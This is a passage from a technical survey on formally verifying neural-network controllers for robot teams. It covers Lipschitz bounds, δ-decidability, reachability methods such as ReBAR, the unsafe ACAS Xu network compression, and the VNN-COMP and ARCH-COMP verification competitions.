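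Strong and colleagues build these constants into their proof. They divide the state space into small cells, which are triangles in two dimensions, and make the barrier function linear on each cell. They then check the condition at the corners. In the sign convention used here, they require

B(x⁺) − λB(x) > b·L·c,

where b limits the slope of the barrier function, L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and c is the size of the cell, including any difference between the control inputs used at its corners. With b = 2, L = 1.1 and c = 0.1, each corner needs a margin of 0.22. Because λB is linear within a cell, its values inside follow exactly from those at the corners, so only the term B(x⁺) needs a margin. Strong and colleagues say their use of this local structure requires less dense data than an ε-net.

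They demonstrate the method only on two-dimensional systems and assume a known Lipschitz constant for the dynamics. They consider this assumption reasonable because many methods can estimate the constant from data, but the guarantee is deterministic only if the value supplied is an upper bound.

In *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2024) treat a very large fleet, such as ride-hailing vehicles, as a distribution over the map and require a numerical score of that distribution to stay at or above zero. They list Lipschitz assumptions for the transitions, the policies, the reward and the confidence of the learned model, and make a separate smoothness assumption about the safety function. They call the policy assumption mild because their networks use Lipschitz continuous activation functions. This ensures that each network has some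 Lipschitz constant, but a covering proof requires the constant's value, which may be enormous.

### How errors grow over a long run

A designer without a certificate might try to cover the starting states and simulate the closed loop from each one. Each step can multiply the distance between two trajectories by up to L_F, so after T steps the score can differ by up to L_h·L_F^T times the distance between their starting states. For L_F = 1.1 and T = 200, which is twenty seconds at ten steps a second, L_F^T is about 1.9 × 10^8. If two trajectories start one millimetre apart, the bound on their final distance is 190 kilometres. With L_h = 4 and a margin of 0.2 metres, each simulated run would guarantee safety only for starting states within about 0.26 nanometres of its own, roughly the width of an atom.

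Real robots can't drift 190 kilometres apart in twenty seconds. The bound is so large because it is calculated as if every step stretched the difference by the most that any step could. So when a proof of this kind fails, we learn little about whether the team is safe. With a constant of 0.9, differences would shrink by a factor of more than a billion over the same period. But a team that responds only to relative positions can't have a constant below 1 in absolute coordinates, because starting every robot one metre further east moves all their later positions one metre east too.

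Errors that enter at every step add up as well. If each step introduces a new error of at most w, the total after T steps is at most

w·(1 + L_F + L_F² + … + L_F^(T−1)).

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) derives a similar bound for a robot that plans its way among agents that react to it. If the robot changes each of its control inputs by at most Δu, its own trajectory moves by at most A·Δu and the other agents' trajectories by at most β·Δu, where

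A = L_Xu·Σ(L_Xx)^t and β = (L_Yx·A + L_Yu)·Σ(L_Yy)^t,

with both sums running from t = 0 to T − 1. Here X stands for the robot and Y for the other agents, and each constant limits how much a change in the second subscript affects the next value of the first. For example, L_Yx measures how strongly the others react to the robot's position.

Suppose L_Xx and L_Yy are both 1.1, L_Xu and L_Yx are both 0.1, and the others do not respond directly to the robot's control input, so L_Yu = 0. After 20 steps, A is about 5.7 and β is about 33. After 200 steps, A is about 1.9 × 10^8 and β is about 3.6 × 10^16. The others' reactions roughly square the growth. A bound of this kind could limit the circular effect from the previous section, in which a new safety margin changes the neighbours' behaviour and so invalidates the data used to choose it. But with these constants, the bound would be useful only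 over short periods.

A certificate avoids the growth because its condition covers only one step, so L_F appears only once, no matter how long the mission lasts. The induction used by Dong and colleagues has the same advantage.

### δ-decidability

Covering fails when g touches zero, and no exact method can handle every such case. *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) proves that an algorithm can still settle questions about a very wide class of functions if it is allowed a small tolerance δ at the boundary.

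Part of Gao and colleagues' motivation came from the Flyspeck project, a formal verification of Thomas Hales's proof about the densest way to pack equal spheres. The project had to check thousands of inequalities involving square roots and arctangents. No algorithm can decide every statement that combines addition, multiplication and the sine function, yet numerical methods were proving the Flyspeck inequalities. The researchers wanted to explain what such methods can guarantee.

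The theory covers computable functions, which a program can calculate to any requested accuracy from sufficiently accurate inputs. These include polynomials, exponentials, minima, maxima, solutions of Lipschitz continuous differential equations, and combinations of these, such as networks with ReLU or tanh units. Every computable function is continuous, because a program can read only finitely many digits of its input before producing an output. On a closed and bounded region, a program can also compute how accurate the input must be. If a function has Lipschitz constant 4, for example, two more binary digits of accuracy in the input than in the output are enough. A collision test that outputs 0 or 1 is not computable in this sense, because at the exact point of contact no finite number of input digits is enough to determine the output.

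Now take the statement "g(x) ≥ 0 for every x in a given box". Its δ-strengthening is the slightly harder statement "g(x) ≥ δ for every x in the box". The algorithm returns one of two answers:

- "true", which means that the original statement holds;
- "δ-false", which means that the strengthened statement fails, so g(x) < δ at some state.

The algorithm first turns the statement into a number, α. It replaces "for every x" with a minimum over the box, "there is an x" with a maximum, "and" with the smaller of two values, and "or" with the larger. In this example, α is the smallest value of g on the box. The algorithm calculates α to within δ/4 and compares the result with δ/2. If the result is at least δ/2, α is greater than δ/4 and the statement is true. Otherwise, α is less than 3δ/4, so the strengthened statement is false. (Gao and colleagues also round δ to a number that a computer can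 store exactly, which changes these fractions slightly.) For a tolerance of one centimetre, the algorithm has to find the smallest gap to within 2.5 millimetres.

When α lies between zero and δ, both answers are correct and the algorithm may return either. "δ-false" can therefore mean that the team collides or that it is safe by less than a centimetre. "True" always proves that the team is safe, and the algorithm always returns "true" when the team's margin is at least δ.

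The tolerance is needed because approximation can't establish that a number is exactly zero. A first calculation might give 0.001 ± 0.002 and a second 0.0001 ± 0.0002, and a slightly negative value could remain possible however far the calculation is refined. Gao and colleagues use a construction based on computer programs to show that no method can settle the question in general. A simple version defines a number that is 2^(−k) if a given program stops at step k, and zero if it never stops. Running the program for long enough gives this number to any desired accuracy. But deciding whether it is exactly zero means deciding whether the program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for every program.

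The region must also be bounded. If either the bounds or the tolerance is removed, the general problem becomes undecidable again. A solver also cannot always determine in advance whether a statement is too close to the boundary. Gao and colleagues prove that if a class of statements is undecidable, it is also undecidable which of them keep their truth value under a small change.

The tolerance makes the question decidable, but the algorithm can still be slow. For formulas built from functions such as the exponential and sine, searching a bounded region for a solution up to a tolerance is NP-complete, like the ReLU problem in the first section. With Lipschitz continuous differential equations and any mixture of "for every" and "there is", the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These results also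 assume a limit on the computation needed to evaluate each expression. Gao and colleagues warn that this computation can grow exponentially with the number of functions applied one after another, as they are over 200 steps of a closed loop.

*Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) extends the approach to systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches, such as a robot that changes between driving and docking modes.

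### Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant

The constant L_F depends on the policy's constant L_π, which nobody can read directly from the weights. A network alternates linear layers with activation functions such as ReLU and tanh, whose slopes lie between 0 and 1. A linear layer with weight matrix W can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most its spectral norm, ||W||. Multiplying the norms of all k layers therefore gives

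L_π ≤ ||W_1||·||W_2||·…·||W_k||.

This bound takes little compute to calculate and is always valid, but it is often far too large. Consider a small network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its true Lipschitz constant is 1, but each of its two layers has a spectral norm of √2, so the bound is 2. The bound is too large because it allows for both units being on at once, which never happens. Ten copies of the network in a row still compute |x|, but the bound rises to 1,024. In a four-dimensional covering proof, an overestimate that large would multiply the number of points by about 10^12.

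Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) note in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* that computing the exact constant is NP-hard. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) reports that the problem remains hard even for networks whose output is a convex function of their input. Researchers have therefore developed bounds that are tighter than the product and require less computation than the exact constant.

The best-known method, LipSDP, uses the fact that when an activation function's input changes, its output changes in the same direction and by no more. It solves a semidefinite program (a convex optimisation problem over matrices) to find the weighted combination of these facts that gives the tightest bound on the change in the whole network's output. The bounds are accurate, but the program requires a lot of computation for deep networks. Xu and Sivaranjani split it into small problems that they solve one layer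 after another, so the computation grows only in proportion to depth.

They also compute a separate bound for each region of inputs. If a ReLU unit stays off throughout a region, small input changes in that region cannot pass through it. In very small regions, their bound comes close to the actual slope at the centre. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) compares local and global bounds for policy networks and finds that the local bounds are never larger and often much tighter. Local bounds suit a covering proof because the verifier can use a different constant in each part of the state space and needs a fine grid only where the policy changes quickly.

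LipMIP uses integer programming to find the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network on a bounded region. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes LipMIP and LipSDP as offering much stronger guarantees than methods that need considerably less computation.

Sampling is faster than any of these methods, but it doesn't produce a proof. The simplest version measures the network's slope at many inputs and reports the largest. CLEVER, a more refined version, estimates the maximum slope from the distribution of the largest observed slopes. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, says that CLEVER handles large networks and often gives close estimates, but provides no formal certificate. The largest observed slope is only a lower bound on the maximum, since the network may be steeper between samples. The one-point counterexample applies to the slope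 as it did to g. If L is too small, the grid has gaps and the proof is invalid, whereas an L that is too large only adds unnecessary points to check.

### Training for smoothness, and what it costs

Engineers can also make the policy's constant smaller during training. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, brought this idea to teams with a method called ERNIE. For each agent, they add to the training objective a penalty

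R(o) = max D(π(o + e), π(o)), over all perturbations e with ||e|| ≤ ρ,

where o is the observation, π(o) is the policy's output and D measures how different two outputs are. A few steps of gradient ascent find an approximately worst perturbation e, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce its effect.

ERNIE was tested on four traffic-light controllers in a two-by-two street grid and on several simulated games. The teams trained in an undisturbed environment and then faced noisy observations, different car speeds or altered traffic. ERNIE's rewards held up better than those of the same algorithm without the penalty. In tests with ten differently initialised teams, the best results were equally good for all methods, so ERNIE's advantage came from avoiding bad results.

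Bukharin and colleagues also prove that good smooth policies exist in smooth environments. For any η > 0, some policy comes within 2η/(1 − γ) of the best possible total reward and has a Lipschitz constant of at most

|A|·ln|A|·L_Q/η.

Here |A| is the number of available actions, L_Q depends on how smooth the environment is, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Halving the permitted loss doubles the limit on the constant.

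The theorem can be applied to teams by treating each combination of the agents' actions as one action, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. If every agent has five actions, |A|·ln|A| is about 8 for one agent, 4,000 for four and 1.6 × 10^8 for ten. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so much smoother policies may exist, but it offers little assurance about large teams.

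Another of their theorems bounds how much noisy observations can change the expected total reward. If the policy's constant is L_π and the error in each observation is at most ρ, the change is at most 2L_πρ/(1 − γ)². This holds even if the environment is not smooth, but the bound can be very weak. With γ = 0.99, L_π = 1 and ρ = 0.01, it is 200. When each reward lies between −1 and 1, the expected total rewards of any two policies can't differ by more than that anyway. The theorem also doesn't guarantee safety, because a collision might reduce the reward only slightly.

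Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* that ERNIE encourages smoothness without certifying a Lipschitz constant. Training reduces the penalty at the observations it visits, and the search for the worst perturbation is approximate. Many later methods also rely on penalties. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) adds one to a standard training algorithm for teams. Even a policy described as "Lipschitz-constrained" may have been trained with a penalty. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) explains that researchers often impose the constraint on stochastic policies by penalising the gradient of the actions' log-probability.

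*Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) reports that researchers moved from global to local smoothness because a globally smooth network was less able to represent good behaviour. Kobayashi and Yamanaka identify three reasons why the original local penalty did not smooth policies enough, and correct them. A four-legged robot trained with their version moved smoothly and coped with sudden changes in its target speed. This result is empirical, and the penalty still doesn't supply the constant that a covering proof needs.

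The alternative is to build the network so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed a chosen value, whatever the weights. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, compared several such designs on the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. They also searched for each network's steepest slope and for the smallest image disturbance that made it lose. The steepest slope they found is a lower bound on the network's true constant.

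| Network design | Certified upper bound | Largest slope found | Score without disturbance | Smallest disturbance that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 | never learned to win |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Cayley layers | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich layers | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | more than 200 |
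| Sandwich layers | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 183 |

Spectral normalisation limits the norm of each layer separately. Because the product of the norms overestimates the network's true Lipschitz constant, the resulting network is much smoother than the designer asked for, and at a bound of 10 it loses almost every point. Sandwich layers limit the combined effect of the layers, so individual layers can have larger norms. Networks built with them score only 0.6 points less than the unconstrained network, and it takes a disturbance more than ten times as large to beat them. How much a smoothness constraint reduces performance therefore depends heavily on how the designer enforces it.

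A bound that is too small still worsens performance. When Barbara and colleagues trained networks to swing a pendulum upright, a bound of 4 lowered the final reward only from −153 to −157, but a bound of 3 clearly harmed control. The best policy for this task switches abruptly between pushing in opposite directions, which a very smooth network cannot reproduce. The Pong networks with a bound of 5 might have improved with longer training.

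A moderate limit can even improve performance. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023), which introduced Sandwich layers, found that a suitable bound improved image classification accuracy, but too small a bound reduced it. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites earlier work in which a smoothness penalty improved both the ordinary performance and robustness of two standard single-agent algorithms.

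For a network that learns by imitating an expert, Wu and colleagues split the worst-case loss relative to the expert into the imitation error and a limit on the harm from noisy observations. A smaller Lipschitz constant lowers the second part but may raise the first, because the network can no longer follow the expert's sharper decisions. In their experiments with simulated walking robots and a balancing task, constraining the constant did not seem to reduce performance much. These were all single-agent tasks, as were Pong and the pendulum. In a team, the Lipschitz bound also grows with the number of agents. If each of ten agents sees the whole joint state and has a policy constant of K, the joint policy's constant can reach √10·K, or about 3.2K.

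The corridor example shows how smoothness can conflict with safety in a team. Suppose two identical robots meet head-on, and each steers fully left when the other is well to its right and fully right when the other is well to its left. If steering runs from −1 to 1 and the policy's Lipschitz constant is 4 per metre, steering can only change from one extreme to the other over at least half a metre of sideways offset. Somewhere in that band, both robots steer straight ahead. If their paths overlap at that offset and neither brakes, they collide. A policy that switched sides abruptly could avoid this, but then the closed loop would have no Lipschitz constant. Having every robot swerve to its own right avoids the conflict, because the direction of the swerve doesn't depend on the offset.

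## Can the trained networks be checked directly?

A Lipschitz constant reduces a whole network to one number. A verifier with access to the weights can do a more detailed analysis. It can compute which actions the networks produce over a set of states, and from those actions, which states the team can enter next.

### Forward and backward reachability

Take the closed loop x⁺ = F(x) from the previous section. Forward reachability starts from the set X_0 of allowed starting states and computes

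X_1 = F(X_0), X_2 = F(X_1), and so on,

where F(X) means every state that F produces from a state in X. The team is safe for T steps if none of the sets from X_0 to X_T contains a collision.

Backward reachability starts from the set C of collision states and computes

P_1 = all x with F(x) in C, P_2 = all x with F(x) in P_1, and so on.

The team is safe for T steps if no starting state lies in C or in any of the sets from P_1 to P_T.

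The two methods always agree when the sets are exact, but exact sets usually take too long to compute, because every ReLU unit that could be on or off may split a set in two. Verifiers therefore enclose each set in a simpler shape, and then the choice of method matters. A forward enclosure covers one set of starting states and has to be recomputed for another. A backward enclosure is a set of dangerous states, which the team can also consult while it is running. If P_1 lies inside C, a single backward step proves safety for all time, by the induction in the first section.

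### A small network by hand

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, use a network small enough to check on paper. It has two inputs, each anywhere between 0 and 1, two ReLU units and a memory z that starts at zero:

y_1 = ReLU(x_2 − x_1), y_2 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2), z⁺ = ReLU(y_1 − y_2 + z).

New inputs arrive at every step, and the requirement is that z never exceeds 2.

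The simplest form of bound propagation computes an interval for each quantity. Since x_2 − x_1 lies between −1 and 1, y_1 lies between 0 and 1. Since x_1 + x_2 lies between 0 and 2, y_2 also lies between 0 and 2. The difference y_1 − y_2 is at most 1 − 0 = 1, so z can rise by at most 1 per step. But z never rises, because y_1 is never larger than y_2. The interval bound is too high because it combines y_1 = 1, which needs x_2 = 1, with y_2 = 0, which needs x_2 = 0.

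Linear relaxation avoids much of this by bounding each unit with a linear function of the inputs. The input to y_2 is never negative, so y_2 = x_1 + x_2 exactly. The input to y_1 runs from −1 to 1, and over that range the bent graph of ReLU lies on or below the straight line joining its two ends, so y_1 ≤ (x_2 − x_1 + 1)/2. Subtracting gives

y_1 − y_2 ≤ 1/2 − (3/2)·x_1 − (1/2)·x_2 ≤ 1/2.

Splitting the input region tightens the bound again. If we cut the square at x_1 = 1/2, the input to y_1 runs only from −1/2 to 1 on the left half, so the straight line fits more closely and the bound there falls to 1/3. On the right half the bound is −1/3. Cutting the left half in two lowers the overall bound to 1/5. Further cuts of this kind never bring it to zero, because y_1 − y_2 actually equals zero all along the edge x_1 = 0, which is the case where the covering argument failed.

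A verifier can instead split on whether a unit is on or off. If y_1 is on, then y_1 − y_2 = −2x_1. If it is off, then y_1 − y_2 = −(x_1 + x_2). Neither expression is ever positive, so z stays at zero.

| Method | Bound on the rise in z per step | Bound on z after three steps | First step at which z ≤ 2 can't be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Linear relaxation | 1/2 | 3/2 | 5 |
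| Linear relaxation, one cut | 1/3 | 1 | 7 |
| Split on the unit y_1 | 0 | 0 | none |

Most current verifiers use a procedure called branch and bound. They compute bounds for a region, stop if the bounds settle the question, and otherwise split the region and try again. Marzari and colleagues note that this can take exponentially many calls to the verifier in the worst case.

### Where the error builds up

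The bounds in the first three rows grow with every step even though z never moves. Each step starts from the previous step's bound and adds its own error.

A closed loop adds other kinds of error. Suppose a robot corrects half of its sideways offset x at every step, so that u = −x/2 and x⁺ = x + u. The offset starts between −1 and 1 metres and halves at each step. A verifier that first bounds u between −1/2 and 1/2, then adds the intervals for x and u, gets a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for x⁺. This range is too wide because adding the intervals ignores how u depends on x, with the robot steering left exactly when it is too far right. After ten steps, the computed offset can be as large as 58 metres, while the true offset is under a millimetre.

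Linear bounds fix this case because they keep u as a function of x when the verifier substitutes it into the dynamics. They don't remove the error from enclosing the result in a simple shape at every step. For example, if an upright square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box that contains it has twice its area, and the verifier must then propagate the whole box through the next step.

### ReBAR: pairs of learned agents

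Dong and colleagues limit this build-up by working backwards from a collision, usually for only one step. Their method, ReBAR (short for relative backward reachability), uses the position of one agent relative to the other, p = p_2 − p_1, so all collisions lie in one small region around p = 0. In absolute coordinates, a collision could happen anywhere on the floor, and almost every position would count as one that might lead to a collision.

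ReBAR distinguishes the backreachable set from the backprojection set. The backreachable set contains every relative position from which some permitted pair of control inputs leads to a collision one step later. The backprojection set contains only the positions from which the two networks' outputs lead to a collision one step later. It is smaller than the backreachable set, especially when the networks are good at avoiding collisions.

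To enclose the backprojection set in a polygon, ReBAR picks a direction a and solves the following problem:

minimise a·p over all joint states in the region, subject to the next relative position lying in C.

If the minimum is b, every dangerous relative position satisfies a·p ≥ b, so all these positions lie on one side of a line. Repeating this for several directions gives the sides of the polygon.

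The constraint includes both networks, so the solver has to represent ReLU units exactly. A unit y = ReLU(v), whose input is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, can be written with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ u·δ, y ≤ v − l·(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces y = v, and δ = 0 forces y = 0. Everything else in the problem is linear, so the problem is a mixed-integer linear program. Allowing δ to take fractional values gives the straight-line bound from the hand example. A unit that bound propagation has shown to be always on or always off needs no δ, so tighter bounds make the program easier to solve.

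The solver treats measurement error as another unknown. Every coordinate of each network's reading may be wrong by up to ε, and the solver can use any error within that limit. The polygon therefore covers the worst case for every direction.

Dong and colleagues first tested two agents of radius 0.5 on a 10-by-10 floor. They trained each network on a million examples to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, a standard collision-avoidance algorithm, and allowed position errors as large as an agent's radius. Computing the polygon took 11.2 seconds. Part of it fell outside the collision set, so ReBAR did not prove the pair safe, even though the networks copied the algorithm with a mean squared error of only 0.001. That part covered positions where the second agent was to the lower right of the first, so the two had to cross paths to reach their goals. The polygon enclosed every dangerous position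 found in two million simulations.

Dong and colleagues say that it also identifies unsafe cases that the sampling missed. But the polygon is an over-approximation, so a position inside it with no simulated collision may be safe.

An unproved pair can still use the polygon during operation. A linear program that doesn't involve the networks checks in 1.4 milliseconds whether any relative position consistent with the current readings falls inside the polygon. If none does, a collision at the next step is impossible. Dong and colleagues also repeated the backward step up to five times to look further ahead.

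Both the polygon and the check cover positions only at whole time steps. In this test each agent can move by 1 in each direction per step, so one agent could be 1.01 to the left of the other and, a step later, 1.01 above it. The straight path between those points passes within 0.72 of the other agent's centre, and two discs of radius 0.5 overlap when their centres are less than 1 apart.

For larger teams, ReBAR checks each pair separately. The test used two to ten agents whose networks had two hidden layers of 20 units.

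| Agents | Pairs | Time per pair, offline | Time per pair, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 202 s | 1.5 ms |
| 5 | 10 | 202 s | 1.3 ms |
| 10 | 45 | 322 s | 1.6 ms |

One computer checking all 45 pairs one after another would need about four hours. The time per pair grows slowly with team size because each pair involves only two networks. But Dong and colleagues did not train these agents to avoid each other, so the experiment measures computing time and does not show that a team of ten can pass verification. In their only example of a complete proof, one agent moves and the other is stationary.

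### What a pairwise proof assumes about the other agents

Each network takes the team's joint state as input, so what agents 1 and 2 do may depend on where agent 3 is. The program for the pair (1, 2) lets agent 3's state take any value in the region and does not use agent 3's policy. If the pair passes, agents 1 and 2 will not hit each other whatever agent 3 does, even if a person is driving it, provided that agent 3 stays in the region and the readings stay within the error bound. Ruling out collisions with agent 3 requires separate proofs, which do need a model of how agent 3 behaves.

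This freedom makes the test so strict that a safe team can fail it. The solver may place agent 3 exactly where it makes agent 1 swerve into agent 2, or pile agents 3 to 10 on top of one another, whether or not the team could ever get into such a position. Checking each pair as if the others were absent would be easier, but the proof would no longer hold once agent 1 swerved to avoid a third agent.

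### ACAS Xu: a collision-avoidance system that failed

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a large table that gives a turn advisory for each situation. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce an early version of the table in a thousandth of the storage space. These networks became the standard test case for neural network verification. Most of that work checked single decisions, such as whether the system advises a turn when an intruder approaches from directly ahead.

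Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the aircraft actually avoid each other. The networks control only one of the two aircraft, called the "ownship". The assumptions favour the system: sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory at once, and the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.

Their method rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the networks. Every state in a grid cell then gets the same advisory, so running a network once gives the advisory for the whole cell, whatever the network's size or design. The analysis starts from cells in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. For a given advisory, the motion over one second is linear, so the method can compute the states one second earlier exactly. It then runs the networks on each cell that these earlier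 states overlap and keeps only the cells where the networks would have issued that advisory. It repeats this until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active. If the analysis reaches that distance, it has found a complete path from a legitimate start to a near-collision.

A coarse grid produced 1,267,200 sets of collision states to trace back. The method usually found an unsafe path in less than a minute, and when Bak and Tran replayed such paths on the original networks without rounding, the aircraft still came too close. In one encounter, a slow ownship turned as soon as the intruder came into range and was hit anyway. In another, the ownship was already moving clear of a faster intruder behind it when the system turned it back into the intruder's path.

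In a third encounter, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision. As it switched, the intruder passed directly behind the ownship, and the angle giving its direction jumped from −π to π. The physical situation had barely changed, but one of the network's inputs had moved from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this discontinuity in the input a strong candidate for the cause.

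Random simulation was much less effective at finding these cases. Each batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters at a constant altitude found about 17 near-collisions. When the aircraft were also changing altitude relative to each other, 100 such batches found about seven in total. The ownship flew at less than 453 feet per second in all the simulated near-collisions, whereas the backward method found one at 964 feet per second.

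The method also proved the rounded system safe when the ownship's speed was restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and finding no unsafe path. Refining the grid will eventually either prove the rounded system safe or find a real failure of the original one, but a proof for the rounded system does not carry over to the original. For the proof to apply, an aircraft would have to fly with the rounding built in, and the controller would then behave like a very large table again. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, and two fast aircraft approaching head-on can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second.

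These networks were an early prototype, so their failures are not evidence about later versions of ACAS X. Current closed-loop tests include VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an encounter with an intruder about 130 feet below a descending ownship, checked over ten seconds of flight. The verifier CORA proved the ownship safe at a descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, even if the pilot always chose the permitted acceleration that brought the aircraft closer. At 22.5 feet per second, safety depended on the pilot's choice. At 25.5 and 28.5, CORA found violations either way. Each check took less than a quarter of a second and covered a range of starting altitudes only four feet wide.

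### Several agents with memory

ReBAR and the ACAS Xu analysis both concern networks without internal memory. Hosseini and colleagues allow each of several agents to have one. At each step, agent i makes an observation o_i of the environment's state x, and its policy computes

(a_i, z_i⁺) = r_i(o_i, z_i),

where a_i is the action and z_i is the memory. The environment then moves to any state in a set that depends on x and all the actions. This set might cover every possible gust of wind, for example. The proof must hold for every choice from it and has no use for probabilities. Whereas RNN-ProVe samples memories that a classifier judges feasible, this method follows all the memories that can arise from the permitted starts.

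The requirements are written in linear temporal logic, which describes behaviour over time with operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". Its basic statements here are linear inequalities on the environment's state. The gap between two disc robots is not linear, so a designer would have to replace each disc with an enclosing polygon.

A bounded requirement, such as "no collision in the next nine steps", covers a fixed number of steps. Hosseini and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always decide whether a piecewise linear system meets such a requirement. Any bounded requirement is a combination of statements of the form "after i steps, this inequality holds", and each statement becomes a mixed-integer program with one copy of the closed loop per step. The program's size grows linearly with the number of steps, but the time to solve it can grow exponentially.

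Unbounded requirements, such as "no collision ever", are undecidable in general, in line with the result of Bournez and colleagues on iterated networks. Hosseini and colleagues offer three partial methods, any of which may return "unknown":

- Checking a finite number of steps can prove that something eventually happens, or find a violation of "always".
- If a run returns to exactly the same state and memory without having reached its target, it can repeat that loop forever, which disproves "eventually".
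- If a set contains all the starting states and the closed loop never leaves it, whatever holds throughout the set holds always. Barrier functions rest on the same idea.

The experiments used bound propagation first, then mixed-integer programming, with the bounds used to remove as many on-off variables as possible. For a simulated lunar lander with two recurrent layers of 32 units, bound propagation alone settled little beyond the first two steps. The combined method checked the lander's angle at the tenth step in 396 to 553 seconds, versus 1,392 to 2,241 seconds for the previous best method. For a cart balancing a pole, the invariant-set method took at most 12 seconds to prove that one policy would keep the pole within tight limits forever. These environments involve sines and cosines, which Hosseini and colleagues replaced with piecewise linear approximations. The proofs therefore apply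 only to the approximations, unless the model includes the approximation error.

The multi-agent test used Simple Spread, a task in which agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. The teams had two or four agents, each with two recurrent layers of eight units. One requirement was that the first agent keeps returning to some landmark, and the other was that it reaches one and stays there. Each part of these requirements had a time limit of up to nine steps, and verification time grew almost exponentially with the limit. The paper reports that the agent stays at a landmark but does not keep returning to one. This is impossible under the formulas as written, because an agent that stays for the required time also satisfies the other requirement. The labels are probably swapped. The test shows that the method can handle four small networks at once for a few steps. Neither requirement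 concerns collisions, so the test does not show how well the method would verify collision avoidance, which matters most for a team of robots.

### What the current tools can handle

Two annual competitions measure progress. One of them, VNN-COMP, tests verifiers on questions about a single pass through a network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. Second place went to vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant.

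The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the largest is an image classifier, and it is checked only against small changes to one picture, in some cases to a single pixel. Networks that control physical systems are far smaller. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The competition allows roughly two minutes for each question about them, and some of these questions once took days to answer. In the *cersyve* benchmark, which contains learned barrier functions, the property must hold across an entire bounded state space. Its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables.

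Some tools can report a property as verified without proving it. Two entrants, NNV and n2v, can use conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee. A third, SobolBox, may report that a property holds after sampling the network's outputs, an answer its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They count a claim of safety as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so an unsound claim can earn full marks.

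ARCH-COMP covers closed-loop systems. In 2026, four tools worked on 12 systems with two to 12 state variables. One of them, CORA, reached a definite answer on 21 of its 23 tests. Some of CORA's results show what makes a system hard to verify.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers of the controller | Time covered | CORA's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor reaching a set altitude | 12 | 3 of 64 units | 5 s | proved in 33 s |
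| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 of 64 units | 6 s | proved in 412 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 units | 6 s | proved in 2.3 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 units | 40 s | unknown after 95 s |

A problem with few state variables can still be hard to verify. The docking problem has only four, but Sasaki and colleagues say that its reachable set "explodes over time" although the simulated runs look stable. The difficulty also depends heavily on training. The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but the one trained on whole sets of states was about 180 times faster to verify.

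The starting sets are small. For a cart balancing a pole, CORA succeeded only after shrinking the set to 40% of its original width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. In a test of a rotating rigid body with six state variables, the starting set is 0.01 wide in each variable. Covering a range of width 1 in every variable with sets of that size would take 10^12 proofs.

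None of the 12 systems has more than one learned agent. The cars, aircraft and spacecraft that the controllers must avoid or approach all follow fixed rules. Three disc robots moving on a flat floor already have 12 state variables, as many as the largest of these systems.

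## Can a learned barrier function be proved correct?

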